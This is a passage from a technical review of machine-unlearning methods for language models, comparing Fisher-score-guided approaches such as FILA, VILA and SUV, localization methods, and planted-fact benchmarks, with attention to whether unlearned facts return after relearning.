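Merullo and colleagues did not run a relearning test. They do not claim that the edit fully removes memorized text, and they expect that further training would bring some of it back.

Another of their tests already suggests this. When they varied the position of the prompt, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and it roughly doubled for the singular-value edit and BalancedSubnet too. Exact recitation is a strict measure because one wrong token counts as a failure and can cause more errors in the rest of the passage, so a fall to 3.4 percent doesn't mean that 96 percent of the information is gone.

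Changes in less-used directions may be harder to reverse. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on text it was supposed to forget. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the few directions in which those activations varied most, and relearning often reversed over 90 percent of that change. It reversed much less of the change in directions with less variation. Their analysis predicts that $T$ steps of relearning reverse a share of about $1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along a direction and $c$ is a constant. For example, if $c\sigma^2T$ is 3 for one direction, relearning reverses 95 percent of the change there, but only 3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

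Targeting the low-variance directions on its own only slightly reduced the accuracy that relearning restored. On questions about cyberattacks, one unlearned model returned to 54.6 percent accuracy after relearning, and the version that targeted those directions returned to 53.9 percent. The original model had scored 57.6 percent. Combining the approach with a technique that filters the gradients lowered the figure to 43.3 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the filter alone. Low variance on the forget set also differs from low average curvature on ordinary text, so the facts that Merullo and colleagues' edit removed could return more easily than these results suggest.

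## Unlearning guided by Fisher scores, and what survives it

To choose which weights to change, an unlearning method has to compare how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the retain set. Most Fisher-guided methods score each weight on both sets and favor those with a high forget score and a low retain score.

*Unlearning with Fisher Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this approach. Here "masking" means switching weights off, not just choosing which ones training may change. The paper reported that masking without further training made the models forget the target data almost completely while keeping most of their performance on the remaining data. Language models have far more weights and broader abilities to preserve, so later methods mostly use Fisher scores to steer training or to scale a change to the weights.

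The way a method combines the two scores can reverse the ranking. The table compares two invented weights.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-set score | 100 | 0.01 |
| Retain-set score | 90 | 0.0001 |
| Forget score divided by retain score | 1.1 | 100 |
| Forget score minus retain score | 10 | 0.0099 |

Unlearning methods that combine Fisher scores in different ways can change different parameters first. If parameter A strongly affects both the forget set and the retain set, and parameter B hardly affects either, B can still have the higher ratio of forget score to retain score while A has the larger difference. A method that divides the scores would then change B first, though B's high ratio may partly reflect noise in its very small retain score. A method that subtracts them would change A first, which could damage what the model should keep.

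### How FILA works

FILA, the method from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, uses the ratio. It was designed to improve unlearning with LoRA adapters, which take little compute to train but often unlearned too slowly or damaged the model's other abilities.

It starts by computing the empirical Fisher diagonal on both sets. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$, the ratio is

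$$R_{ij}=\frac{\tilde F^{\text{forget}}_{ij}}{\tilde F^{\text{retain}}_{ij}}.$$

FILA then looks for two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product approximates $W$ most closely where the ratios are high:

$$\min_{A,B}\sum_{i,j}\big(R_{ij}\,(W-BA)_{ij}\big)^2.$$

This problem has no direct solution, and solving it iteratively would be slow. FILA therefore gives all the weights in a row the same importance, $s_i=\sqrt{\sum_j R_{ij}}$. It multiplies each row of $W$ by $s_i$, keeps the largest few components of the singular value decomposition, and then divides each row by $s_i$ to undo the scaling. It splits the result between $B$ and $A$ to initialize the adapter.

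Finally, FILA replaces $W$ with $W-BA$, freezes that matrix, and trains only $B$ and $A$. The frozen matrix and the adapter $BA$ initially add up to $W$, so the model's outputs don't change until training begins. After training, FILA merges the adapter back into the matrix.

Averaging over each row discards most of the detail in the scores. A down-projection matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 45 million ratios, and averaging reduces them to 4,096 numbers. A single bad ratio can also distort a whole row. If one weight in a row of 11,008 has a ratio of 1 million because its retain score is tiny, and the rest have a ratio of 1, the row's average is about 92 times what it would be if every ratio were 1.

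The adapter contains more than knowledge from the forget set. If every row had the same importance, FILA would move the largest components of $W$ into the adapter, whatever the forget set contained. PiSSA, an existing initialization method, is designed to do this. Unequal row importance changes which components FILA selects, but the model may still use those components for ordinary text.

### What FILA achieved

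The effect of FILA depends heavily on the unlearning loss. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* introduced FILA together with an "inverted hinge loss," which makes the correct token less likely and the model's best alternative more likely. The main baseline was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

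The table shows results for Llama2-7B on TOFU after training small rank-4 adapters to make it forget 10 percent of the invented authors. The last column is the p-value from a test comparing the model with one that never learned about those authors. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models.

| Model | Probability of the forgotten answers | General utility | p-value |
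|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.63 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| Never learned the authors | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Inverted hinge, ordinary adapter | 0.87 | 0.64 | $4\times10^{-15}$ |
| Inverted hinge, FILA | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Gradient difference, ordinary adapter | 0.92 | 0.62 | $2\times10^{-16}$ |
| Gradient difference, FILA | 0.00 | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-21}$ |

Combined with the inverted hinge loss, FILA made the model forget much more without lowering its utility, but with gradient difference it destroyed the model. Larger adapters could also make the model forget too much. At rank 16, FILA with the inverted hinge loss cut the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.02, far below the 0.15 of a model that had never learned them, and the p-value fell to about $10^{-9}$.

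FILA therefore seems to speed up whatever changes the loss produces. Part of this speedup may come from the adapter's larger starting values rather than from Fisher scores. An ordinary adapter starts with $B=0$, so its product $BA$ changes slowly at first. FILA starts with larger values in both matrices, so a training step of the same size changes $BA$ more.

The main experiments compare FILA only with ordinary adapters. A FILA adapter with shuffled ratios might well be faster than an ordinary adapter too. Comparing FILA with versions that use random ratios, or equal ratios for every weight, would show how much the Fisher information contributes.

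### VILA's objection

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, argue that FILA misreads the squared gradient as a variance. For a weight's gradient $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]=\mathrm{Var}(g)+\big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2.$$

The two sides are equal without the last term only if the average gradient is zero. A forget set is a deliberately chosen part of the training data, so its average gradient usually isn't zero, even if training has brought the average over all the data to zero. The VILA method subtracts the square of the average gradient from the score on each set before taking the ratio.

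The true Fisher doesn't have this problem, because its average gradient is zero for any forget set. Drawing tokens from the model would therefore avoid it, but Kim and colleagues correct the empirical score instead.

VILA ignores the average gradient, which may not suit unlearning. Suppose one weight has a gradient of +1 on every forget example, and another has +1 on half of them and −1 on the other half. Both have an average squared gradient of 1, but VILA scores the first weight 0 and the second 1. The first weight may be the one that unlearning could use, since moving it in one direction would raise the loss on every forget example.

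VILA still improved on FILA in most tests. The next table gives the base-10 logarithm of the TOFU p-value for Llama2-7B after forgetting 10 percent of the authors. Values closer to zero are better, and −1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Kim and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 95 percent of the model's original utility. NPO is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

| Unlearning loss | Ordinary adapter | FILA | VILA |
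|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −16.61 | −17.27 | −1.18 |
| NPO | −13.84 | −11.06 | −4.59 |
| Inverted hinge | −7.70 | −0.47 | −0.40 |

VILA helped greatly with gradient difference but hardly at all with the inverted hinge loss, where FILA already did well. VILA's advantage was also clear on real text in MUSE-Books, which measures how closely a model can reproduce passages from the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 85.5. After NPO training, the score fell to 14.3 with an ordinary adapter and 2.8 with VILA, but only to 85.0 with FILA, so using FILA's ratios was worse than using none.

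VILA makes two changes to how FILA computes the scores, so Kim and colleagues tested one of them, the variance correction, on its own in Phi-1.5B, a smaller model. The correction improved the p-value in eight of nine combinations of loss and forget-set size. They also drew a forget set at random from TOFU, which should make the average gradients on the two sets similar. As their explanation predicts, FILA and the corrected version then performed about equally.

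On Llama2-7B with the inverted hinge loss, the size of the average gradient worked slightly better than VILA's gradient variance on the 5 and 10 percent forget sets and equally well on the 1 percent set. With gradient difference, the variance worked much better. VILA's correction seems useful, but these results don't show that variance is the quantity that locates knowledge.

### The cost of the scores

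Kim and colleagues also found that computing FILA's ratios could take longer than retraining the model. The table gives GPU-hours for Llama2-7B on TOFU.

| Share of authors to forget | Retraining without them | FILA: computing the ratios | FILA: unlearning | VILA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.28 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 2.18 | 1.21 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 2.08 | 9.10 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

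With a 10 percent forget set, computing the ratios took more than four times as long as retraining. This comparison makes FILA look worse than it would in practice, because retraining here means fine-tuning an existing model on about 3,600 short questions and answers. Retraining to remove something learned in pretraining would take far longer. FILA's computing time also rose more than sevenfold when the forget set doubled from 5 to 10 percent. Computing one squared gradient per example should take roughly twice as long for twice as many examples, so the larger increase may come from the implementation.

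VILA saves time by attaching small random adapters to the model and measuring only the adapters' gradients. It multiplies the variances of these gradients to estimate each original weight's score, which cuts the extra storage from 25 gigabytes to 0.3. The derivation assumes that the adapters' average gradients are negligible, which partly conflicts with the objection to FILA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption isn't strictly accurate, and got better results when they computed the variances in full.

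On Phi-1.5B, this shortcut without the variance correction performed about as well as FILA's full calculation. FILA reduces its scores to one number per row anyway, so the shortcut probably lost little weight-level detail that FILA would have used.

### Scaling a change instead of training an adapter

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the scores without a separate round of unlearning. Task arithmetic fine-tunes the original model on the forget set alone, records how each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the model that needs to forget. Subtracting them in full also damages other knowledge, so Cai and colleagues multiply the change in each weight by

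$$\frac{g_f^2}{g_f^2+g_r^2},$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the weight's average gradients on the forget and retain sets. If $g_f$ is 3 and $g_r$ is 1, the method subtracts 90 percent of the change. If the gradients are the other way round, it subtracts 10 percent.

Cai and colleagues call this a Fisher approximation, but they average the gradients over each whole dataset before squaring them. This gives the square of the average gradient, which VILA removes, keeping only the variation around the average. Both methods improve on their starting points even though they use different quantities, so their success is weak evidence for any one account of what the scores measure.

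They also compute the gradients on the original model, before it has learned about the invented authors. A large gradient at that stage can show where the model would learn a fact, but not where it stores one. They report that using the model that had learned about the authors made a negligible difference.

The table shows TOFU results for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues averaged these results over forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 percent. The two middle columns show how much of an answer the model can complete word for word.

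| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 |
| Trained only on retained authors | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 |
| Full subtraction | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 |
| Scaled by squared gradients | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Scaled by absolute gradients | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 |

Scaling by squared gradients doubled the knowledge the model kept about the retained authors, though the model still lost much of its original knowledge. Absolute gradients worked nearly as well, so squaring contributed little.

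As a control, this study multiplied the weight changes by random numbers between 0 and 1, which gave very unstable results. Multiplying them all by the same constant could work reasonably well if the constant was right. Scaling by gradients did better than both, which suggests that the gradients carry useful information about individual weights. A stricter control would shuffle the gradient-based multipliers among the weights, because uniform random numbers also differ from those multipliers in how often they fall near 0 or 1.

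### A Fisher penalty for copyrighted books

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SUV*, subtract the scores instead of dividing them. They trained Llama 3.1-8B to stop reproducing passages from 500 famous books, most of them under copyright, by teaching it to prefer invented continuations. A penalty discourages changes to each weight unless its Fisher score on the memorized passages is higher than its score on the retain set:

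$$\text{penalty}_i=\log\!\left(\frac{(\Delta\theta_i)^2}{(\Delta F_i)^2}+1\right),$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the weight and $\Delta F_i$ is the difference between its scores, with a small positive minimum. For very small changes, the penalty on weight B in the first table is about a million times that on weight A, although FILA's ratio would favor changing B.

The method also uses gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with training on the retain set. One version applies both safeguards together, and another trains a separate model with each and adds the two sets of weight changes. The second version reduced the number of test passages whose overlap with the original exceeded 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 1,264 to 23.

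The ablation results show what the Fisher penalty contributed. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning.

| Version | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.4% | 71.7% |
| Unlearning with no safeguards | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| Fisher penalty only | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Gradient projection only | 65.0% | 72.0% |
| Both, applied together | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Both, trained separately | 64.6% | 71.3% |

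The Fisher penalty prevented most of the damage, but so did gradient projection without the penalty. Xu and colleagues did not include a random mask or a uniform penalty in their main comparisons, so any reasonable limit on how far the weights move might have protected the model about as well, as in the experiments on further training.

### What a small retain set leaves out

All these methods need the retain set to represent everything the model should still know. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. If each example has about 100 tokens, the set contains about 200,000 tokens, so a fact that appears once per million tokens will probably be missing. The set would need about 3 million tokens to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

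The ratio of forget score to retain score can single out weights for unlearning because a fact they support is missing from the retain set. Suppose a weight helps the model recall both something in the forget set and the name of an obscure town's river. Its forget score is 0.01. The retain set never mentions the river, so the weight's retain score is only 0.000000001. The ratio is therefore 10 million, which makes the weight look like an ideal target.

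The gap is especially wide in TOFU, because its retain set consists of other invented authors. A weight with a low Fisher score on that set matters little for facts about those authors, but it may still matter for history or medicine. TOFU also tests some real-world facts after unlearning, and FILA with the inverted hinge loss preserved most of them. Such tests can detect widespread damage, but not the loss of facts they don't cover.

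Unlearning more easily damages knowledge close to the forget set, and that damage is easier to overlook. Ataee and Triantafillou used RMU, which does not choose weights by Fisher score, to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by 48.4 percent of its original value, and accuracy on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security fell by 27.9 percent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, so the damage could easily have gone undetected with a retain set drawn only from general text.

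Adding related text to the retain set would help, but it would also lower the ratios of weights that the forget set shares with that text. This might make some of the target facts harder to remove.

### Whether the facts are still there

The earlier yes-or-no example shows how a model can stop giving an answer without losing the fact behind it. Unlearning could leave the weight of 6.907 unchanged and add a second weight of −6.907, so the two would cancel and the model would guess. The fact would still be stored in the first weight, and removing the second would restore the answer.

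Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by training on harmless data, or even with a single training step. If a model answers correctly after retraining on the forget set itself, it may have learned the answers again rather than recovered them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this ambiguity. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first set. For example, if a model has unlearned the birthdays of many unrelated people, retraining it on some of those birthdays gives it no information about the rest. If it can then answer questions about the rest, the information must have survived in the weights.

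For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. None of the methods they tested chose weights by Fisher score. They also found that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a reason for caution about Fisher-guided methods evaluated mainly on TOFU, where the model learns the facts in fine-tuning.

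ConceptVectors, a benchmark from Hong, Yu and colleagues in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), identifies vectors in a model's MLP weights that promote words related to a particular concept, and then checks whether unlearning changes them. The existing methods they tested, none of them Fisher-guided, barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect on the output. Directly damaging the vectors removed much more of the knowledge.

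ConceptVectors could also test whether the Fisher ratio gives high scores to the weights in these vectors. The result would still depend on having identified the right vectors, so experiments that plant facts in known weights are useful.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested how easily six unlearning methods could be reversed in two language models. Brief further training often restored the original behavior. Fisher information was one of several measures of how far the models had changed internally, but none of the six methods used it to select weights.

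### How Fisher scores shift after unlearning

The TRIAGE evaluation by Ataee and Triantafillou did include FILA, paired with the inverted hinge loss. It compared how far 12 methods shifted the four language models' empirical Fisher scores on the forget set, on related text the models should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted method should shift the scores mainly on the forget set.

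The table shows results for five methods of training Llama-3.1-8B to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. DPO trains a model to prefer one response over another. The last two columns give the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Method | Shift on forget set | Shift on related text | Shift on general text | Accuracy lost, forget set | Accuracy lost, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
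| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Ataee and Triantafillou sorted the methods into four classes. ATU changed almost nothing, RMU was "partially localized," DPO changed related text at least as much as the forget set, and FILA and gradient ascent were "globally destructive." FILA shifted the scores on all three kinds of text by similar amounts and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text about a thousandfold.

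These labels describe a particular run, not a method in general. RMU fell into three different classes depending on the model. FILA might also have done better with different settings. But when Kim and colleagues required FILA to keep 95 percent of another model's general ability, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only from 64 to 61 percent. The two studies suggest that FILA has trouble removing this kind of knowledge without damaging much else.

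A damaged model can look secure in the relearning test. After a fixed amount of further training, accuracy on the forget set rose by 27 percentage points for the RMU model, but by no more than about 1 point for the models in the FILA and gradient ascent group. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the small gains to general collapse. A model that has lost most of its abilities may be unable to relearn facts quickly, whether or not traces of them remain.

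A shift in the Fisher scores also doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. Across the 11 models in the relearning test, a larger shift on the forget set tended to go with more recovery. The blocked fact in the yes-or-no example shows how this can happen. The first weight, which holds the fact, doesn't change. But adding the second weight lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.999 to 0.5, which raises the first weight's empirical Fisher score 250,000-fold, from 0.000001 to 0.25.

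## Experiments that plant facts in chosen weights

The unlearning experiments so far could not show whether a Fisher score had picked the right weights, because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary language model hold a particular fact. Comparing the score with another importance score would prove little, because most such scores use gradients or activations. Two of them could agree because both favor weights with large inputs, even if those weights don't hold the fact.

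In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call this kind of check circular. To avoid the circularity, researchers first choose a set of weights, then train the model on invented facts while allowing those facts to change only the chosen weights. They can then see whether an unlearning method changes the same weights, and whether changing them makes any difference. Chang, Thomason and Jia planted memorized passages this way in their INJ benchmark, but they didn't use it to test unlearning.

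### How WAGLE and MemFlex choose weights

The planting experiments are partly a response to two unlearning methods, WAGLE and MemFlex, that use gradients to decide where to unlearn.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, estimate how much the loss on the forget set would change if they scaled one weight slightly and the model then readjusted to keep its loss on the retain set low. For a weight $\theta_i$ with gradient $f_i$ on the forget set and $r_i$ on the retain set, the score is proportional to

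$$S_i=\theta_i f_i-\frac{r_i f_i}{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of scaling the weight, and the second is the effect of the readjustment. The constant $\gamma$ represents the curvature of the retain loss. Jia and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ for every weight, though a separate Fisher score for each weight could be used instead. They treat squared gradients only as a rough guide to the size of $\gamma$, which they set to $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and $10^4$ for a task about the Harry Potter books.

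With the smaller constant, the second term can be much larger than the first. If a weight is 0.02 and its retain gradient is 0.0001, then $r_i/\gamma$ is 100 and the score is close to $-100f_i$. WAGLE ranks scores by their absolute size, so in this case it favors weights with large gradients on both sets. FILA's ratio would tend to rank those weights lower.

Jia and colleagues compared their method, WAGLE, with a random mask. When they used the NPO loss to make Llama2-7B-chat forget TOFU authors, WAGLE averaged 0.960 on forgetting and 0.619 on utility. A random mask averaged 0.955 and 0.423, and training every weight averaged 0.958 and 0.562. WAGLE also beat the random mask on both measures with two other losses, where its lead was larger on forgetting and much smaller on utility than with NPO.

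*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MemFlex. For facts the model should forget, MemFlex replaces the correct answer to a question with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages over five such replacements. It uses random answers because the correct answer to a confidently known fact produces almost no gradient. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the derivative has a size of 0.001 for the right answer and 0.999 for the wrong one. MemFlex computes a retain gradient in the same way for facts the model should keep, then trains only the modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. Tian and colleagues reported an average improvement of 7.97 percent over existing methods on their measure of success.

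### Random value vectors do as well

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, doubted comparisons like these because researchers usually stop each method at a single point. By then, one method may have made the model forget more while another let it keep more, so it is hard to say which is better.

The experiments used value vectors. A value vector consists of the down-projection weights that lead out of one MLP neuron, and the neuron adds this vector to the residual stream when active. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 value vectors of 4,096 weights each, so a tenth of them contain about 188 million weights, or a little over 2 percent of the model.

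Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by each method, let NPO change only the top 10 percent, and compared the results with changing a random 10 percent. To trace the whole trade-off, they blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions. They measured how readily each blend could complete answers from the forget and retain sets, then calculated the area under the resulting curve. The table shows that area and the logarithm of TOFU's p-value when the model still had 95 percent of its original utility. Higher values are better for both, which for the logarithm means closer to zero.

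| Vectors chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: p-value | OLMo2-7B: area | OLMo2-7B: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

"Activations" ranks vectors by how strongly their neurons respond to the forget set. Random choice did best in every column. The gap between WAGLE and random choice in Llama's area is within the noise, but on OLMo2 it is far larger than the variation between random seeds.

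The learning rates suggest a possible explanation. Lee and colleagues tuned the rate so that each method brought the model close to complete forgetting. Random vectors needed a rate of 0.00006, and WAGLE's needed only 0.00001. WAGLE may therefore have found vectors that strongly affect the forgotten answers, but using them didn't preserve everything else any better than using random vectors did. This is only weak evidence, because Lee and colleagues used the same rate for both methods in a later test with 5 percent of the vectors.

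The comparison changed both methods somewhat, since WAGLE normally scores single weights and MemFlex scores LoRA modules. Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form, training the top 80 percent of individual weights, and it still did slightly worse than a random 80 percent, with an area of 0.532 against 0.536. This test is weak, because a random mask of that size would contain about 80 percent of the weights WAGLE chose, but its result agrees with the main one. So does the result of a test that replaced NPO with RMU, where WAGLE's area was 0.005 higher but its p-value figure was lower.

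### Planting facts in a tenth of the value vectors

WAGLE and MemFlex might have failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues chose which vectors would store the facts. They first trained all of each model's weights on the TOFU authors it should keep. Then they picked a random 10 percent of the value vectors and trained only those on the remaining authors.

They unlearned these authors in two ways, both times starting from the same model. The "oracle" version could change only the vectors that held the planted facts, and the other version could change only a different random 10 percent. They repeated the comparison with four unlearning losses and five random seeds. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that puts more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently.

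| Loss | Llama: planted vectors | Llama: other vectors | OLMo2: planted vectors | OLMo2: other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing where the facts were stored made no detectable difference. Across both measures, the p-values for the 16 comparisons ranged from 0.31 to 0.72. Five seeds can't prove that two methods are equal, but the planted vectors did better in only nine of the 16 comparisons, and the largest gap in the table is 0.007. An experiment with synthetic phone numbers, email addresses and other personal records gave a similar result.

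These losses depend only on the model's final output, so Lee and colleagues also trained the unlearned model to match the MLP outputs, in every layer, of a copy of the Llama model that had never learned the forgotten authors. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to succeed.

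That conclusion depends on what counts as success. When unlearning changes only the other vectors, the vectors with the planted facts stay exactly as they were. The changes must therefore cancel the facts' effect, much as a second weight of −6.907 cancels the first in the yes-or-no example. Restoring the other vectors would bring all the facts back. Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, so their results show how well the facts were suppressed while each model kept its other abilities, but not how easily the facts would return.

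### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues planted facts at a finer scale, in single weights scattered across the attention and MLP layers of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and they did test whether the facts came back. Their benchmark, LACUNA, is separate from the Lacuna Inc. competition entry.

The facts were personal details of 1,200 synthetic people, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap. They chose no weights from the embeddings, the normalization layers or the last two transformer blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group. They mixed this text with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, which could change every weight.

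Both models learned enough of the details to be useful, though fewer than with unrestricted training. Their general benchmark scores stayed close to the originals. The largest difference was 4 points, for the 7B model on ARC-Easy, and its score on a harder version of that test moved in the opposite direction. With masks covering 1 or 2 percent of the weights, neither model could memorize the details reliably.

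The people to forget came from three of the groups, so the weights to target made up 15 percent of those available. The table shows the results for email addresses on the 1B model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that pushes less hard on an answer as the model forgets it. The oracle uses gradient difference but can change only the weights where the forgotten people were planted. The "exact match" columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still gets right.

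| Method | Exact match, forget set | Exact match, retain set | Change in MMLU | Localization (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows more evidence of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside the target, so 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues measured that evidence in several ways, such as how far a weight moved and whether it moved back toward its value before planting, and reported each method's best score. SimNPO therefore made the model forget most of the addresses while barely favoring the weights that held them. Its localization was just as poor for the other three kinds of detail and on the 7B model.

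They then tested whether the forgotten details would return. They trained each unlearned model briefly on questions about other synthetic people, made 200 attempts to extract each forgotten person's details, and counted how many of the 100 people had details leak at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle to leaking phone and driver's license numbers. The two methods also tended to leak details of the same people, which suggests that some details are hard to remove by either method.

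On the 7B model, the oracle preserved general knowledge much better than SimNPO did. SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail it removed, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5 points. But the oracle also changed far fewer weights, used a different loss, and trained at half the learning rate, so targeting the right weights may not explain the whole difference. The study doesn't include a random mask of the same size, trained with the same loss, which would show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right weights.

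### Why the two results differ

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether it helps to know where a fact is stored, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts went | Whole value vectors in MLPs | Single weights in attention and MLPs |
| Other training | The retained authors | Billions of tokens of general text, changing every weight |
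| What the oracle competed with | The same loss on the wrong vectors | Other methods, with different losses and more weights free to change |
| Main measure | Forgetting against retention | Forgetting, retention, localization and later leakage |

Lee and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the right location improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention, because only the location changed in their comparison. The oracle's lower leakage and better retention in *LACUNA* could come from its loss or its smaller mask rather than its location. Another complication is that training on the general text could change every weight throughout the planting, so other parts of the model could adapt to the planted facts and may have come to help recall them.

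The two results could also both be right. A model that cancels a fact can have the same trade-off curve as one that erases it, but the cancelled fact should be easier to recover.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this with facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change their answers about which sport particular athletes play. In one version, they trained the MLP layers where information about the athlete's sport first appears in the model's activations. In another, they trained the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing, a method for locating parts of a model that strongly affect its answer. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20 percent of the original answers returned in the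 first version, compared with as much as 63 percent in the causal tracing version.

So location seems to affect how durable unlearning is, at least for these facts. The evidence is narrow, because on the other tasks Guo and colleagues tried, relearning was either too easy or too hard for location to make a difference. Their explanation for the effect is that causal tracing tends to select components that help the model output an answer it has already retrieved. The Fisher diagonal also scores weights by their effect on the output, so it could have the same bias.

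### What planted facts imply about low-scoring weights

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Boglioni and colleagues computed Fisher scores, so their experiments bear indirectly on the Fisher diagonal. They are relevant because both groups chose their weights at random.

A random mask selects weights regardless of importance, so about 99 percent of the selected weights should fall outside the model's top 1 percent by Fisher score. The models still learned the planted facts. If a developer had frozen the top 1 percent to protect general knowledge, nearly all the weights available for those facts could still have changed. This suggests that facts can be stored mostly in weights with unremarkable scores, which is consistent with low-scoring weights being more than spare capacity.

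That isn't proof, because the few high-scoring weights in each mask could have stored most of the planted facts. Suppose a model has 6 billion weights available for planting. A random 5 percent is 300 million weights, of which about 3 million would score in the top 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues got most of the benefit of reinforcement learning from the top 0.1 percent of a model's weights, so 3 million high-scoring weights might be enough to store a good deal. The failure of the 1 and 2 percent masks also fits this explanation. Those masks contained millions of weights, far more than a few hundred people's phone numbers should need, but perhaps too few of those weights learn quickly.

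A direct test would plant facts only in weights with low Fisher scores. Yang and colleagues come fairly close with FisherEdit, which penalizes each weight's squared change in proportion to its Fisher score. A weight with a hundredth of the score can move ten times as far for the same penalty. Their good editing results show that a model can learn new facts when the method favors changes to low-scoring weights. But the penalty still allows changes to high-scoring weights, so those weights may store part of each fact.

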